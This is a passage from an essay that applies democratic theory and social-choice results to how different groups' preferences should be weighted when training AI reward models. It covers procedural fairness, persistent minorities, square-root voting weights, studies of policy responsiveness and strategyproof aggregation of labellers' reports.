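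Procedural parity requires that groups have influence and that they have the same amount. Fairness in Estlund's sense supports only the second requirement. The useless reward model described at the start is like his coin flip, because it gives every response the same score and so gives all groups equal influence only by giving them none.

Estlund's definition of procedural fairness is open to dispute. Many people would say that a procedure that ignores everyone's wishes is unfair to all of them, and he admits that procedural fairness is "paper-thin" only as he defines it. But someone who chose a different definition would still have to explain why people's choices should affect the result. Estlund's own explanation is that suitable democratic arrangements tend to make better decisions than chance, in a way that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept, so his theory is partly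 instrumental.

Estlund's account of fairness favours giving votes to persons rather than groups. If two people exchange group memberships but keep their opinions, the result stays the same under one vote per person, but may change under one vote per group if the groups differ in size. Estlund allows exceptions, and suggests that the votes of Native Americans should perhaps count for more in some decisions about reservations. But the reason for an exception must be something other than fairness.

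### Predicting what people want and doing what they say

Estlund also discusses a puzzle similar to the reward model that nobody labelled. Suppose electrodes could read everyone's political attitudes, and the government treated the readings as votes. Policy would follow people's views at least as closely as it does in an election. Estlund thinks this would still fall short of democracy, because people's views would control policy without the people themselves controlling it.

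His analogy is a dinner invitation. You have told a friend never to invite you just because you would like to be invited. The friend correctly guesses that you secretly want an invitation and invites you for that reason. You can still reasonably take offence, because the friend acted on a guess about your wishes instead of on what you said.

In politics, he adds, claims to know what people really want are as open to dispute as claims to know what is just. Even someone who guesses correctly needs a reason why the guess should settle the matter. The point about dispute is weaker for reward models, because a developer can test predictions on new comparisons and publish the results, and a group could then see that the model is accurate. But the dinner example doesn't depend on doubts about accuracy, because the friend guessed right and the complaint was about being overruled.

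Giving every group's labels equal weight may not meet this standard either. Estlund describes a vote as an intentional contribution to a decision, even when the voter knows it probably won't matter. A paid annotator who marks the clearer of two answers may not know that the mark will help decide how a model treats millions of people. Such labels resemble electrode readings more than votes. To have a say in Estlund's sense, annotators would need to know what they were deciding, and Coyne's authority role seems to require this too.

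### Being treated as an equal

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), offers an intrinsic argument that does more than appeal to fairness. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Institutions should advance people's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what their interests are and what treating them equally involves. Everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests.
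3. People must therefore be able to see that institutions treat them as equals. If a few people had the final say, the rest could reasonably suspect that the few were favouring themselves.
4. An equal say is a form of equal treatment that people can recognise even when they think the decision is wrong.

Estlund contrasts Christiano's emphasis on publicly visible equality with his own reliance on the quality of decisions. One advantage of Christiano's approach is that it does not depend on voters choosing well.

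The argument assumes people share institutions they can't easily leave and have roughly equal stakes in them. Because it is based on individuals' interests, it supports an equal say for each person. A group would have a separate complaint only if its members had less say than other people.

A table of equal errors may not meet the demand for visible equality. Different measures of error can conflict, so people could agree on the table and still dispute whether it showed equal treatment. Influence over a model is also hard to see, and the usual measures of it disagree. Christiano's argument therefore seems to favour simple rules that outsiders can check, such as having every participant give the same number of labels on the same pairs of responses, even if the resulting influence is only roughly equal.

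Niko Kolodny's argument from 2014 starts from relations between people. He considers it bad in itself for some people to stand above others, and his book from Kolodny (2023) traces much of political thought to a concern with avoiding inferiority. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, sets out the three relations that Kolodny objects to:

- Some people have more power over others and aren't firmly committed to refraining from using it because that would wrong them.
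- Some people can give orders that others mostly obey, again without that commitment.
- Some people's attributes generally attract more consideration than other people's, in ways that should apply to everyone or to no one.

These relations are less objectionable if everyone always has an equal opportunity to leave them. Where nobody can leave, equal influence over the terms makes the relations less objectionable, which is why democracy matters in a state that people can't easily escape.

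Kolodny's argument is therefore strong for an AI system that a welfare office uses for everyone, but weak for a chatbot that people can easily replace. The argument mainly concerns individuals, but his objection to unequal consideration also covers a developer who discounts labels because of the labellers' race or accent. Even if groups had equal influence, the developers would still be above them all, because developers choose the prompts, the starting model and the penalty for drifting from it.

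*Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that inequalities of power are not themselves a form of social inequality and are only contingently connected with it. If that is right, a group with less influence over a model wouldn't automatically have lower social standing than the others, though it might have other complaints.

### Impact and influence

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), doubts that equal power is an ideal. He first separates two meanings of power. A person's *impact* is the difference they can make alone, by voting for one option instead of another. Their *influence* also includes the difference they make by persuading others. A group's influence over a model, as earlier sections used the term, is close to Dworkin's impact. A group that writes the instructions for annotators, or convinces the public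 that good answers are short, has additional influence in his sense.

Equal impact among citizens requires one vote each and districts of equal size. Dworkin considers equal impact too weak to explain what people value in democracy. Two citizens still have equal impact if the government censors one and lets the other speak. Citizens of a dictatorship also have equal power, because none of them has any.

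Comparing citizens with officials raises the opposite problem, because no representative system could give a voter as much impact as a president. Citizens and officials could have roughly equal influence if officials always voted as most of their constituents wished, since a senator's own opinion would then count for no more than any constituent's. But Dworkin thinks people want officials to lead, at least on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on what people prefer.

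Equal influence among citizens looks more attractive, because it is unfair for a Rockefeller to have more sway than a poor person. Dworkin replies that we can object to the unjust distribution of wealth behind that influence without objecting to unequal influence as such. If wealth were fairly distributed, he would see nothing wrong with some people having more influence because they studied politics, spent more of their fair share on campaigns or earned others' trust. Citizens who held back to avoid having too much influence would, he says, be performing "a pointless minuet of deference" instead of arguing for what they believed.

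Dworkin applies the same test to groups. He agrees with the complaint that women have too little power in most societies. But suppose a society had removed all economic, social and cultural discrimination against women, and the average man and woman still had unequal influence. He doubts that this difference would be a defect in itself.

These doubts apply only partly to reward models. They are reasons to allow unequal influence when it comes from persuading people, but much of the inequality between groups in training has nothing to do with persuasion. In the earlier regression example, one group had four times the influence of another because the responses it compared differed twice as much in length. Someone following Dworkin's approach would look at such causes and could condemn them without requiring every group to have equal influence.

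### Judging procedures by their results

Arneson holds the instrumental view that a society should have whichever political system would bring the best consequences, judged by impartial moral standards. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004), he argues that a person has a right to political power only to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. He concludes that nobody is entitled by birth to an equal say, for the same reason that nobles aren't entitled by birth to rule.

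Arneson's main example is a party of five people who find themselves high on a mountain and must stay roped together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two have never climbed. The beginners propose equal votes, since the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the experts, arguing that nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable harm on others. To meet objections, he also considers lower stakes (broken bones or a freezing night) and a mountain so tall that the descent takes a lifetime, but he still finds no right to a vote.

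The example is persuasive partly because all five want to get down safely. It would be less persuasive if two wanted to go down the north side, where they live, and three the south. The mountaineers' skill would help on either route but wouldn't settle which one to take. Dworkin similarly distinguishes decisions whose right answer depends on preferences, such as whether to build a baseball stadium or an ice rink, from those whose right answer doesn't, such as whether capital punishment is wrong. He thinks voting is a good way to find the answer only for the first kind. Deciding how blunt a chatbot should be is more like choosing between the stadium and the rink, while deciding whether its medical advice is correct is more like finding a safe route down a cliff.

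Estlund rejects rule by experts, arguing that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His objection is strongest when reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, but on Arneson's mountain the guides' track records make it fairly clear who they are.

Arneson also argues that an autocracy could have more social equality than a democracy. He imagines a ruler who has no rivals but keeps everyone else on equal terms, and compares this with Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, which he pictures as a working democracy whose stable Protestant majority passed laws subordinating Catholics. Catholics had votes and free speech, but he argues that the society ranked very low on social equality by any sensible weighing. Kolodny could reply that living under a ruler is itself a serious inequality. Arneson accepts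 this, but denies that it must outweigh all the others.

An instrumentalist, who rejects an intrinsic right to an equal say, need not aim for outcome parity. They could aim for the lowest average error, the lowest error for the worst-served group, or relations of equality among users. Whether to weight persons or groups equally would also depend on results. Wu and colleagues found that equal group weights gave slightly better estimates of national opinion. An instrumentalist could accept that as a reason to use them, but Christiano and Kolodny would consider it irrelevant.

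### Can influence be levelled down?

Equal influence appears to have an advantage over equal error. A developer can equalise errors by making the model less accurate for the group with fewer errors, without improving it for anyone else. Lowering one group's share of influence must raise another's, because the shares add up to one.

But the advantage comes from measuring influence in shares. The amount of influence that groups have can fall without changing their shares. In the example with one setting, suppose the developers add a penalty λ(x − d)² that pulls the setting x towards their own default, d. If the groups want t₁, t₂ and t₃, and their weights add up to one, the best setting is

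x = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + λd) / (1 + λ)

A group's influence is now its weight divided by 1 + λ. With equal weights, each group has an influence of 1/3 when λ is 0, 1/6 when it is 1, and 1/30 when it is 9. Each group keeps one third of the groups' combined influence, while the default's influence rises from zero to 90%. A strong drift penalty has a similar effect on a language model.

Voting rules can reduce one person's influence without increasing anyone else's. The next table again covers three people who each independently vote yes or no with equal probability.

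| Rule | Decisiveness | Share of total decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 decides alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Majority | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 3/4 each |
| One ballot drawn at random | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 2/3 each |
| Unanimity needed to pass | 1/4 each | 1/3 each | 5/8 each |
| Coin flip | 0 each | undefined | 1/2 each |

Replacing voter 1's rule with a coin flip is levelling down in both senses, because voter 1 loses all decisiveness and half of their success while the others gain neither. Majority rule also equalises influence, but it makes voters 2 and 3 better off. The three equal rules between the extremes have identical shares, so a developer who reported only shares couldn't distinguish them.

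Whether there is any reason to move to a coin flip depends on why influence matters. An instrumentalist would see none, unless the move has other good effects, because it harms one person and helps nobody. But Arneson notes that Kolodny's view requires only that nobody have more influence than anyone else, not that citizens have any positive influence. A random process that no citizen controlled would satisfy it. The coin flip frees voters 2 and 3 from voter 1's power, even though they win no more often.

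Levelling down may be easier to defend for influence than for error, because control over a shared model gives a group power over others, while having its choices predicted very accurately does not. But this defence works only if the influence disappears. If it passes to the developers' default, the groups are equal to each other but all subject to the developers.

### A voice that changes nothing

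Psychologists have studied whether people care about having a say when it doesn't improve their results. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people value a chance to speak both because it might get them what they want and because it shows that they are respected members of the group.

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. The experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

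The students who spoke too late had a voice but no influence over the goal, so the experiment gives little support to procedural parity as such. It also didn't compare equal with unequal influence. If the finding carries over to AI, a company could make its rules seem fairer by inviting comments it had already decided to ignore. That practice would be wrong according to Christiano's and Kolodny's arguments, however satisfied the participants were, because the company would still be deciding alone.

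## What if equal votes leave the same group losing every time?

A *persistent minority* is a group that loses most votes even though its votes count as much as anyone else's. It is the hardest case for procedural parity because the group can't point to any inequality in the procedure. Some proposed remedies keep everyone's influence equal, while others give up that equality to get better results.

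Suppose 100 people share a model, with 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and the two groups prefer opposite responses to every prompt. If each person has one vote, A always wins. The rule gives everyone equal power, and in practice nobody can change a result alone. A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from each person gives B's preferred response a probability of 40%. If the starting model gives both responses even odds and the drift penalty β is 0.1, as in the earlier example, users would see B's preferred response only about 1.7% of the time.

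A group can lose every vote even if the majority is not hostile to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on democracy distinguishes persistent minorities from victims of majority tyranny, since a majority may try to treat a minority well but have a different idea of what good treatment is.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule secures only formal political equality, because it does not account for "the power of numbers". The vote of a member of group A counts no more than that of a member of group B, but the member of A benefits from belonging to a larger group that votes the same way.

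### Limits on the majority's authority

Christiano's argument for an equal say depends on people being able to see that institutions treat them as equals, so it also limits what a majority may do. If a majority takes away a minority's votes or basic freedoms, it publicly treats its members as inferiors, and its decision has no authority over them. A persistent minority may keep all these rights and still live under rules that always reflect other people's judgment. Christiano thinks this weakens the majority's authority over the minority. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) examines this part of Christiano's theory.

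These limits leave everyone's vote equal and change only how far the losers must accept the result. For a chatbot, that might mean letting the minority use a different one. That option would not help people who depend on a welfare office with only one system.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose replacing equal votes with power proportional to people's stakes in any decision, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Feeling strongly about a question isn't enough to give someone a high stake. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election.

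To state the idea formally, let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. Let f be a concave function, which rises more slowly at higher levels, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

w_i = |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote in their own interest, the winner is always the option with the higher sum of f(I_i). Each side's total weight equals what its members stand to gain from winning, as measured by f, so the side with more to gain wins.

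Suppose the 100 people use a hospital chatbot and disagree about two questions. Group B wants warnings about ingredients that its religion forbids, and group A finds the warnings a nuisance. Group A wants short answers, and group B wants long ones. The stakes below are already measured by f.

| Question | Stake per person, A and B | One vote each, A to B | Weighted votes, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
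| Ingredient warnings | 1, 3 | 60 to 40 | 60 to 120 |
| Length of answers | 2, 1 | 60 to 40 | 120 to 40 |

With one vote each, A wins both questions, and the total benefit is 60 + 120 = 180. With weighted votes, each group wins the question that matters more to it, and the total rises to 240. Each member of A loses 1 unit compared with equal votes, and each member of B gains 3.

People can also have equal influence overall but unequal influence on each question. If each person divides one vote between the two questions in proportion to their stakes, B wins on warnings by 30 to 20, and A wins on length by 40 to 10.

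Weighting by stakes doesn't help a minority that has the same stakes as everyone else. If every stake in the table were 1, A would win both questions. But if f is concave, a minority that has become worse off by losing has higher stakes. Suppose f is the square root, A's members are at a level of 9 and B's are at 1, and winning would raise a person's level by one. Each member of A has a weight of √10 − √9 ≈ 0.16, and each member of B has a weight of √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41, so B wins by 16.6 to 9.7.

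Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we would still need a vote even if we knew everyone's stakes, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to people, not which option they favour. A hospital could know that a rule about ingredients matters more to B without knowing which one B wants.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that their principle fits Christiano's reasoning better than equal votes do, because equal votes can let many people with small interests outvote fewer people with large ones. Christiano could answer that people disagree about the size of their stakes, so whoever sets the weights has more say than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept a similar argument about moral competence. They refuse to weight votes by competence above a minimum level because there is no publicly acceptable way to measure it. They say that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, but people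 disagree about justice too. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, raise objections to weighting votes by stakes and defend a different criterion.

### Proportional representation, vetoes and reserved powers

Proportional representation gives each group a share of seats close to its share of votes. If the assembly then decides by majority, a group with 40% of the seats still loses every vote against a united 60%.

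Extra votes help a minority more when the majority is divided. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) describes a parliament where four parties have 42, 24, 20 and 14 seats. The largest party needs a partner, and any of the other three will do, so each of them has a sixth of the total voting power. Then the party with 24 seats breaks up and its members join the other parties, which now have 54, 26 and 20 seats. The party that grew from 20 seats to 26 has lost all its power, because the largest party now has a majority and no longer needs a partner.

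Another way to get proportional results is to draw one ballot at random for each question. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, and B wins 40% of the time. A model could do something similar by giving B's preferred response 40% of the time. But a lottery doesn't account for how much each side has at stake. In the hospital example, its expected total benefit is 172, less than the 180 from majority rule.

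A veto lets each group block changes. If the groups disagree about everything, nothing changes, so the veto protects B only if B likes the status quo, which for a model is whatever the developers started with.

Reserved powers let one group decide a question alone. If B decides about warnings and A decides about length, the result is the same as with weighted votes, and nobody has to measure stakes exactly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey interpret both local government and individual rights this way, since individual rights leave people in charge of matters that affect only them.

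| Arrangement | Is influence equal? | Result in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Yes | A wins both questions |
| Proportional seats, then a majority vote | Roughly | A wins both questions |
| Random ballot | Yes | B has a 40% chance of winning each question |
| Votes weighted by stakes | No, B's members have three times as much weight as A's on warnings and half as much on length | Each group wins one |
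| Reserved powers | No, only one group has any on each question | Each group wins one |
| A veto for each group | Between groups but not between persons | The chatbot stays as it was |

Abizadeh argues that institutions that restrain majorities, such as federalism, need not depart from democracy. The 2025 essay *When Should the Majority Rule?* is more cautious. It accepts that democracies need some limits on majorities, but warns that such limits can subvert democracy and that treating them all alike can lead people to defend outdated ones.

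### The Penrose square-root rule

When groups vote as blocs, giving individuals equal influence can require giving small groups more power than their share of the population. This follows from a rule Lionel Penrose published in 1946.

Suppose each country's citizens vote on a question, and its minister then votes with the majority in a council. A citizen changes the council's decision only if their vote tips the country and the country's vote tips the council. If a country has N voters who vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one vote tips the country is about

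√(2 / (πN))

A voter's chance of tipping the vote at home is 1 in 1,253 in a country with one million voters and 1 in 3,760 in a country with nine million. The voter in the larger country is a third as likely to tip the vote, so giving all voters equal influence requires the larger country to have three times the power in the council, rather than nine times. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

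Suppose a council has one country of nine million people and three countries of one million each. The large country has two votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three of the five votes. The large country is decisive in six of the eight ways the other countries can vote, and each small country is decisive in two of eight. Every citizen has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding the result.

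The rule applies to power, which isn't the same as the number of votes. If the large country had three votes and the three small countries had one each, a majority would be four of six, and the large country would have seven times the power of each small one. With only two countries, no allocation of votes satisfies the rule, because the larger one has either all the power or the same amount as the smaller one.

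Votes and power can match much more closely in a large council. Życzkowski and Słomczyński considered a system that gave each of the 25 countries then in the European Union votes proportional to the square root of its population, and required 62% of the votes to pass a proposal. They calculated that Germany would have 10.37% of the votes and 10.36% of the power.

The two-country problem also disappears if a model averages the groups' positions. Suppose a developer finds the majority answer in a group of nine million people and in a group of one million, then trains a model on a weighted average of the two answers. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give every person the same influence. If the developer instead averaged the individual answers within each group, equal influence would require weights proportional to group size, as before, which are 9/10 and 1/10.

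#### When members of a group vote alike

The square-root rule assumes that people vote independently. If the people in each country share an inclination instead, as in Kirsch's earlier example, the chance that one vote tips a country of N voters is about 1/N, so the country with nine million voters needs nine times the power.

Several studies have found that the rule is sensitive to this assumption:

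- Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, find that polarisation between constituencies quickly makes plain proportionality the fairer rule.
- Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, look for the weights that keep a council closest to the popular vote. If members of each group share a common belief, the best weight is a constant plus an amount proportional to the group's population.
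- *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports a similar split for welfare, with square-root weights best when voters are independent and proportional weights best when each constituency's voters all agree.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) acknowledges the problem but keeps the square-root rule for the European Union. It cites an argument that correlations between voters tend to weaken over time, which matters because the system is meant for future use.

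Neither rule solves the problem of persistent minorities. In the example with four countries, if everyone in each country votes alike, square-root power lets three million people in the small countries outvote nine million in the large one. Proportional votes would prevent this but make the large country a dictator. If it always disagreed with the small countries, they would lose every time.

### Agreement without influence in American politics

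American politics may be a reverse case, where a group often gets the policies it wants but has little influence over them. Researchers distinguish *agreement* (how often policy matches a group's wishes) from *responsiveness* (how much the group's support raises a policy's chance of adoption). These roughly correspond to success and decisiveness.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. They estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of interest groups, and checked whether each change happened within four years. These are the estimated effects on adoption:

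| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and that they get what they want because richer people want it too.

#### How often do the groups disagree?

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that because of this coincidence, policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even when the two groups' levels of support differ. Gilens's reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that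 this comparison covered only 5.1% of the data, and that giving the middle class the same success rate would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the proposals.

These numbers are relevant to how satisfied people should be with policy. They don't show that the middle class has influence, because a group can get the policies it wants as long as more powerful people happen to agree with it.

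Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of policies, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Bashir (2015) likewise found that middle-income people won 47% of the 185 cases where the two groups took opposite sides.

Winning almost half of these disagreements doesn't prove equal influence either. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposals became policy, so the side that preferred the status quo usually won. Bashir notes that middle-income people were more often on that side when the groups disagreed. If officials had ignored both groups and adopted a third of the disputed proposals, the middle class should have won more than half of the disagreements. It won 47%, which may mean the affluent had some extra influence, although with 185 cases the shortfall could be chance.

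Bashir's main criticism is that the two groups' effects are hard to separate because their preferences are so closely correlated (0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error). In simulations where the true effect of middle-income preferences was about 0.4, Gilens and Page's method estimated it to be near zero more than 20% of the time.

#### Simpson's paradox

Another common method looks only at policies on which two groups' support differs by more than 10 percentage points. Using this method on 723 policies, Gilens estimated an effect of 0.02 for people at the 10th percentile of income and 0.46 for people at the 90th. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) argues that the method can hide real responsiveness. The invented numbers below show how.

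| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Adoption rises with support from the poor both among the policies that the rich like more and among those that the poor like more. But across all the policies, those with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor have the same average adoption rate, 40%, so officials seem to ignore the poor. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

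Two very different explanations fit these numbers exactly:

- *Officials follow only the rich.* The adoption rate is 15 points plus half the support among the rich.
- *Officials respond equally to both groups.* The adoption rate is 10 points plus a quarter of each group's support, and policies that the rich like more get another 10 points for some other reason.

Enns simulated data of the second kind, in which each group had the same effect, 0.164. The usual method estimated −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, close to Gilens's results. After a correction for the paradox, the estimates were 0.30 and 0.34. But when Enns simulated officials who followed only the rich, the corrected estimates were almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.32. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show which group policy follows. He also finds that Gilens and Page's regression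 is too sensitive to the assumed amount of survey error to settle the question.

Policies with more support among the rich than among the poor have a better chance of adoption. If the rich cause this, they have more influence even under the second explanation. Enns leaves open whether they do, but points out that the pattern doesn't always help them. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare. The other 83% of the affluent didn't support the cut, so a better chance of adoption would hardly have benefited them.

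The results also say little about billionaires, since Enns puts the 90th percentile of family income at about $155,000 in 2022.

Developers can test for influence more directly than political scientists can, by changing one group's labels and retraining the model.

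## Which standard holds up when groups misstate their preferences?

Both standards rely on what groups report, and a group can sometimes get a better result by exaggerating. Misreporting undermines equal error more, because developers can measure error only against the reports. Groups can still have equal influence when some reports are false, but they also still have an incentive to misreport.

Suppose three groups want a model's setting to be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the third group reports 1. Error here means the plain distance between the setting and what a group really wants. Developers could choose the setting by any of these rules:

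- The *mean* of the reports is what training with equal weights and squared distance produces.
- The *median*, or middle report, has the lowest total distance from the reports.
- The *midpoint* between the lowest and highest reports has the smallest worst-case distance, so minimax training picks it.

| Rule | Setting if all are honest | Setting if the third group reports 1 | Largest true error, honest | Largest true error, after the false report |
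|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Midpoint | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the midpoint rule, the false report gets the third group exactly the setting it wanted. That setting is 0.4 away from every group's report, so the developers would see perfect outcome parity, even though the true errors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

Under the mean, each group moves the setting by a third of any change in its report, so influence is equal whether or not the reports are true. But this also lets groups gain by exaggerating. The midpoint rule gives all the influence to the lowest and highest reports. Exaggeration can't shift the median, but in this example the other two groups agree, so the third can't change the setting with any report. It is a persistent minority, and its error is twice what it would be at the midpoint.

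The other groups might exaggerate too. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, the first two groups would report 0 and the third would report 1. The mean would be 0.33, which happens to match the honest result, and the midpoint would be 0.5.

### Rules that don't reward misreporting

A rule is *strategyproof* if no group can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof because a group that wants a higher setting than the median can change the result only by reporting a setting below it, which moves the result further from what the group wants.

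Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every efficient rule that treats voters alike and never rewards a voter for misreporting. Each rule takes the median of the voters' reports and a smaller number of fixed ballots. The theorem assumes that voters report only their favourite setting and like other settings less the further they are from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that, under the same assumption, these rules also resist manipulation by coalitions.

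With three groups, adding one fixed ballot at 0 and one at 1 gives the ordinary median of the reports, and adding two at 0 always gives the lowest report. No choice of fixed ballots produces the mean or the midpoint.

Adding fixed ballots at 1/3 and 2/3 makes the median match the mean when groups take opposite extremes. If one group reports 1 and two report 0, the median of the five ballots is 1/3, and if two groups report 1, it is 2/3. No other pair of fixed ballots does this. With wishes of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the setting is 1/3 even if the third group reports 1, so that group's error is 0.27 instead of the 0.4 it has under the ordinary median. But the deciding ballot is a fixed one, so whoever chooses the fixed ballots has some of the power.

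### What strategyproofness costs the worst-served group

In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) asked how close a strategyproof rule can come to the smallest possible worst-case error. They described the problem as choosing where to put a public facility on a street.

For rules that don't use chance, the best achievable factor is two. Always choosing the lowest report achieves it, because the greatest distance to any group is then the full distance between the extremes, and choosing the midpoint would halve it.

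No such rule can do better. Suppose two groups report 0 and 1 and the rule picks 0.6. (If it picks a setting below 1/2, the mirror image of this argument applies.) Suppose also that the second group really wants 0.6. The best setting would then be 0.3, with a worst-case error of 0.3. To keep the error below twice that, the rule would have to pick a setting strictly between 0 and 0.6 when the groups report honestly. But then the second group could report 1 and get exactly the 0.6 it wants. With squared distance, the factor of two becomes four.

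A lottery lowers the factor to 3/2. It picks the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each, and their midpoint with probability 1/2. In the example, the third group's expected error is 0.2 whether it reports 0.6 or 1. Exaggerating moves the midpoint closer to what the group wants, but it moves the highest report far enough away to cancel the gain.

No strategyproof lottery can guarantee an expected worst-case error below 3/2 times the minimum. Suppose two groups want 0 and 1. At least one of them, say the second, has an expected error of at least 1/2. If that group reports 2 instead, the result must still be at least 1/2 away from 1 on average, or the group would gain by misreporting. Now suppose the second group really wants 2. Since 1 is the midpoint between 0 and 2, the expected worst-case error is at least 3/2, compared with 1 if the midpoint were chosen.

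### Averaging preferences that have a direction

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a method for combining people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, averages the lists, and uses the averaged weights to score the outcomes and pick the one with the higher score. Only the direction of the averaged list matters, because doubling every weight doesn't change any decision.

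In their model, a majority and a minority each have uniform preferences. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed decisions, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. For a minority of 30%, their formulas give 29.6% of disputes if the two groups' directions are 30 degrees apart, 25.8% at 90 degrees and 12.5% at 150 degrees.

Strategic reports make this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way until the average points where the majority wants. If the groups reach a pair of reports that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, such a pair exists when the directions the two groups want are less than about 155 degrees apart. At wider angles, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

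The result assumes that groups know each other's sizes and can report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members needn't coordinate, since each would choose the same false report alone. They also consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to misreport, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategyproof and gives the minority its proportional share, but the outcome depends heavily on who is chosen.

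### Misreporting in learning from human feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods reward misreporting. In one of its examples, adapted here to chatbots, response A scores 1/2 for both clarity and humour, while response B scores 3/4 for clarity and 0 for humour. If one labeller cares only about clarity and another only about humour, A has the higher total benefit, 1 against 3/4. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as they like clarity, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The same misreport works against MaxMin-RLHF, the method for protecting the worst-served group, if the second labeller values both features equally.

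Their main theorem is that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all of them value the same second choice at almost 1. The second choice would give a total benefit of nearly 10. Letting a random labeller decide is strategyproof, but it gives a total of about 1. The proof generalises this kind of example to all strategyproof methods using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting with three or more options, and its extension to lotteries.

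To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and propose a median method. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the policy's shortfall from the best possible is at most roughly

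√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Leaving that and constants aside, 1,000 labellers and 15 features would require 15 million comparisons per labeller to bring the term down to 1. The bound may be loose, but it guarantees little at realistic sizes. The added assumption is also demanding. It requires that the policy can vary each feature independently of the others, but making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer. The March 2025 version of the paper contains proofs but no experiments.

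Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for ordinary pooled training. They assume the deployed model is asked the same questions as in training and picks each response with the probability it learned. On average, people then fare as if the model answered each question by drawing a random labeller and copying their choice. If labellers who answer honestly always choose the response they prefer, they can't gain by misreporting.

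The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different uses of the scores. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, the policy always picks the response with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can change which response it picks. Developers who optimise hard against a reward model are closer to this case.

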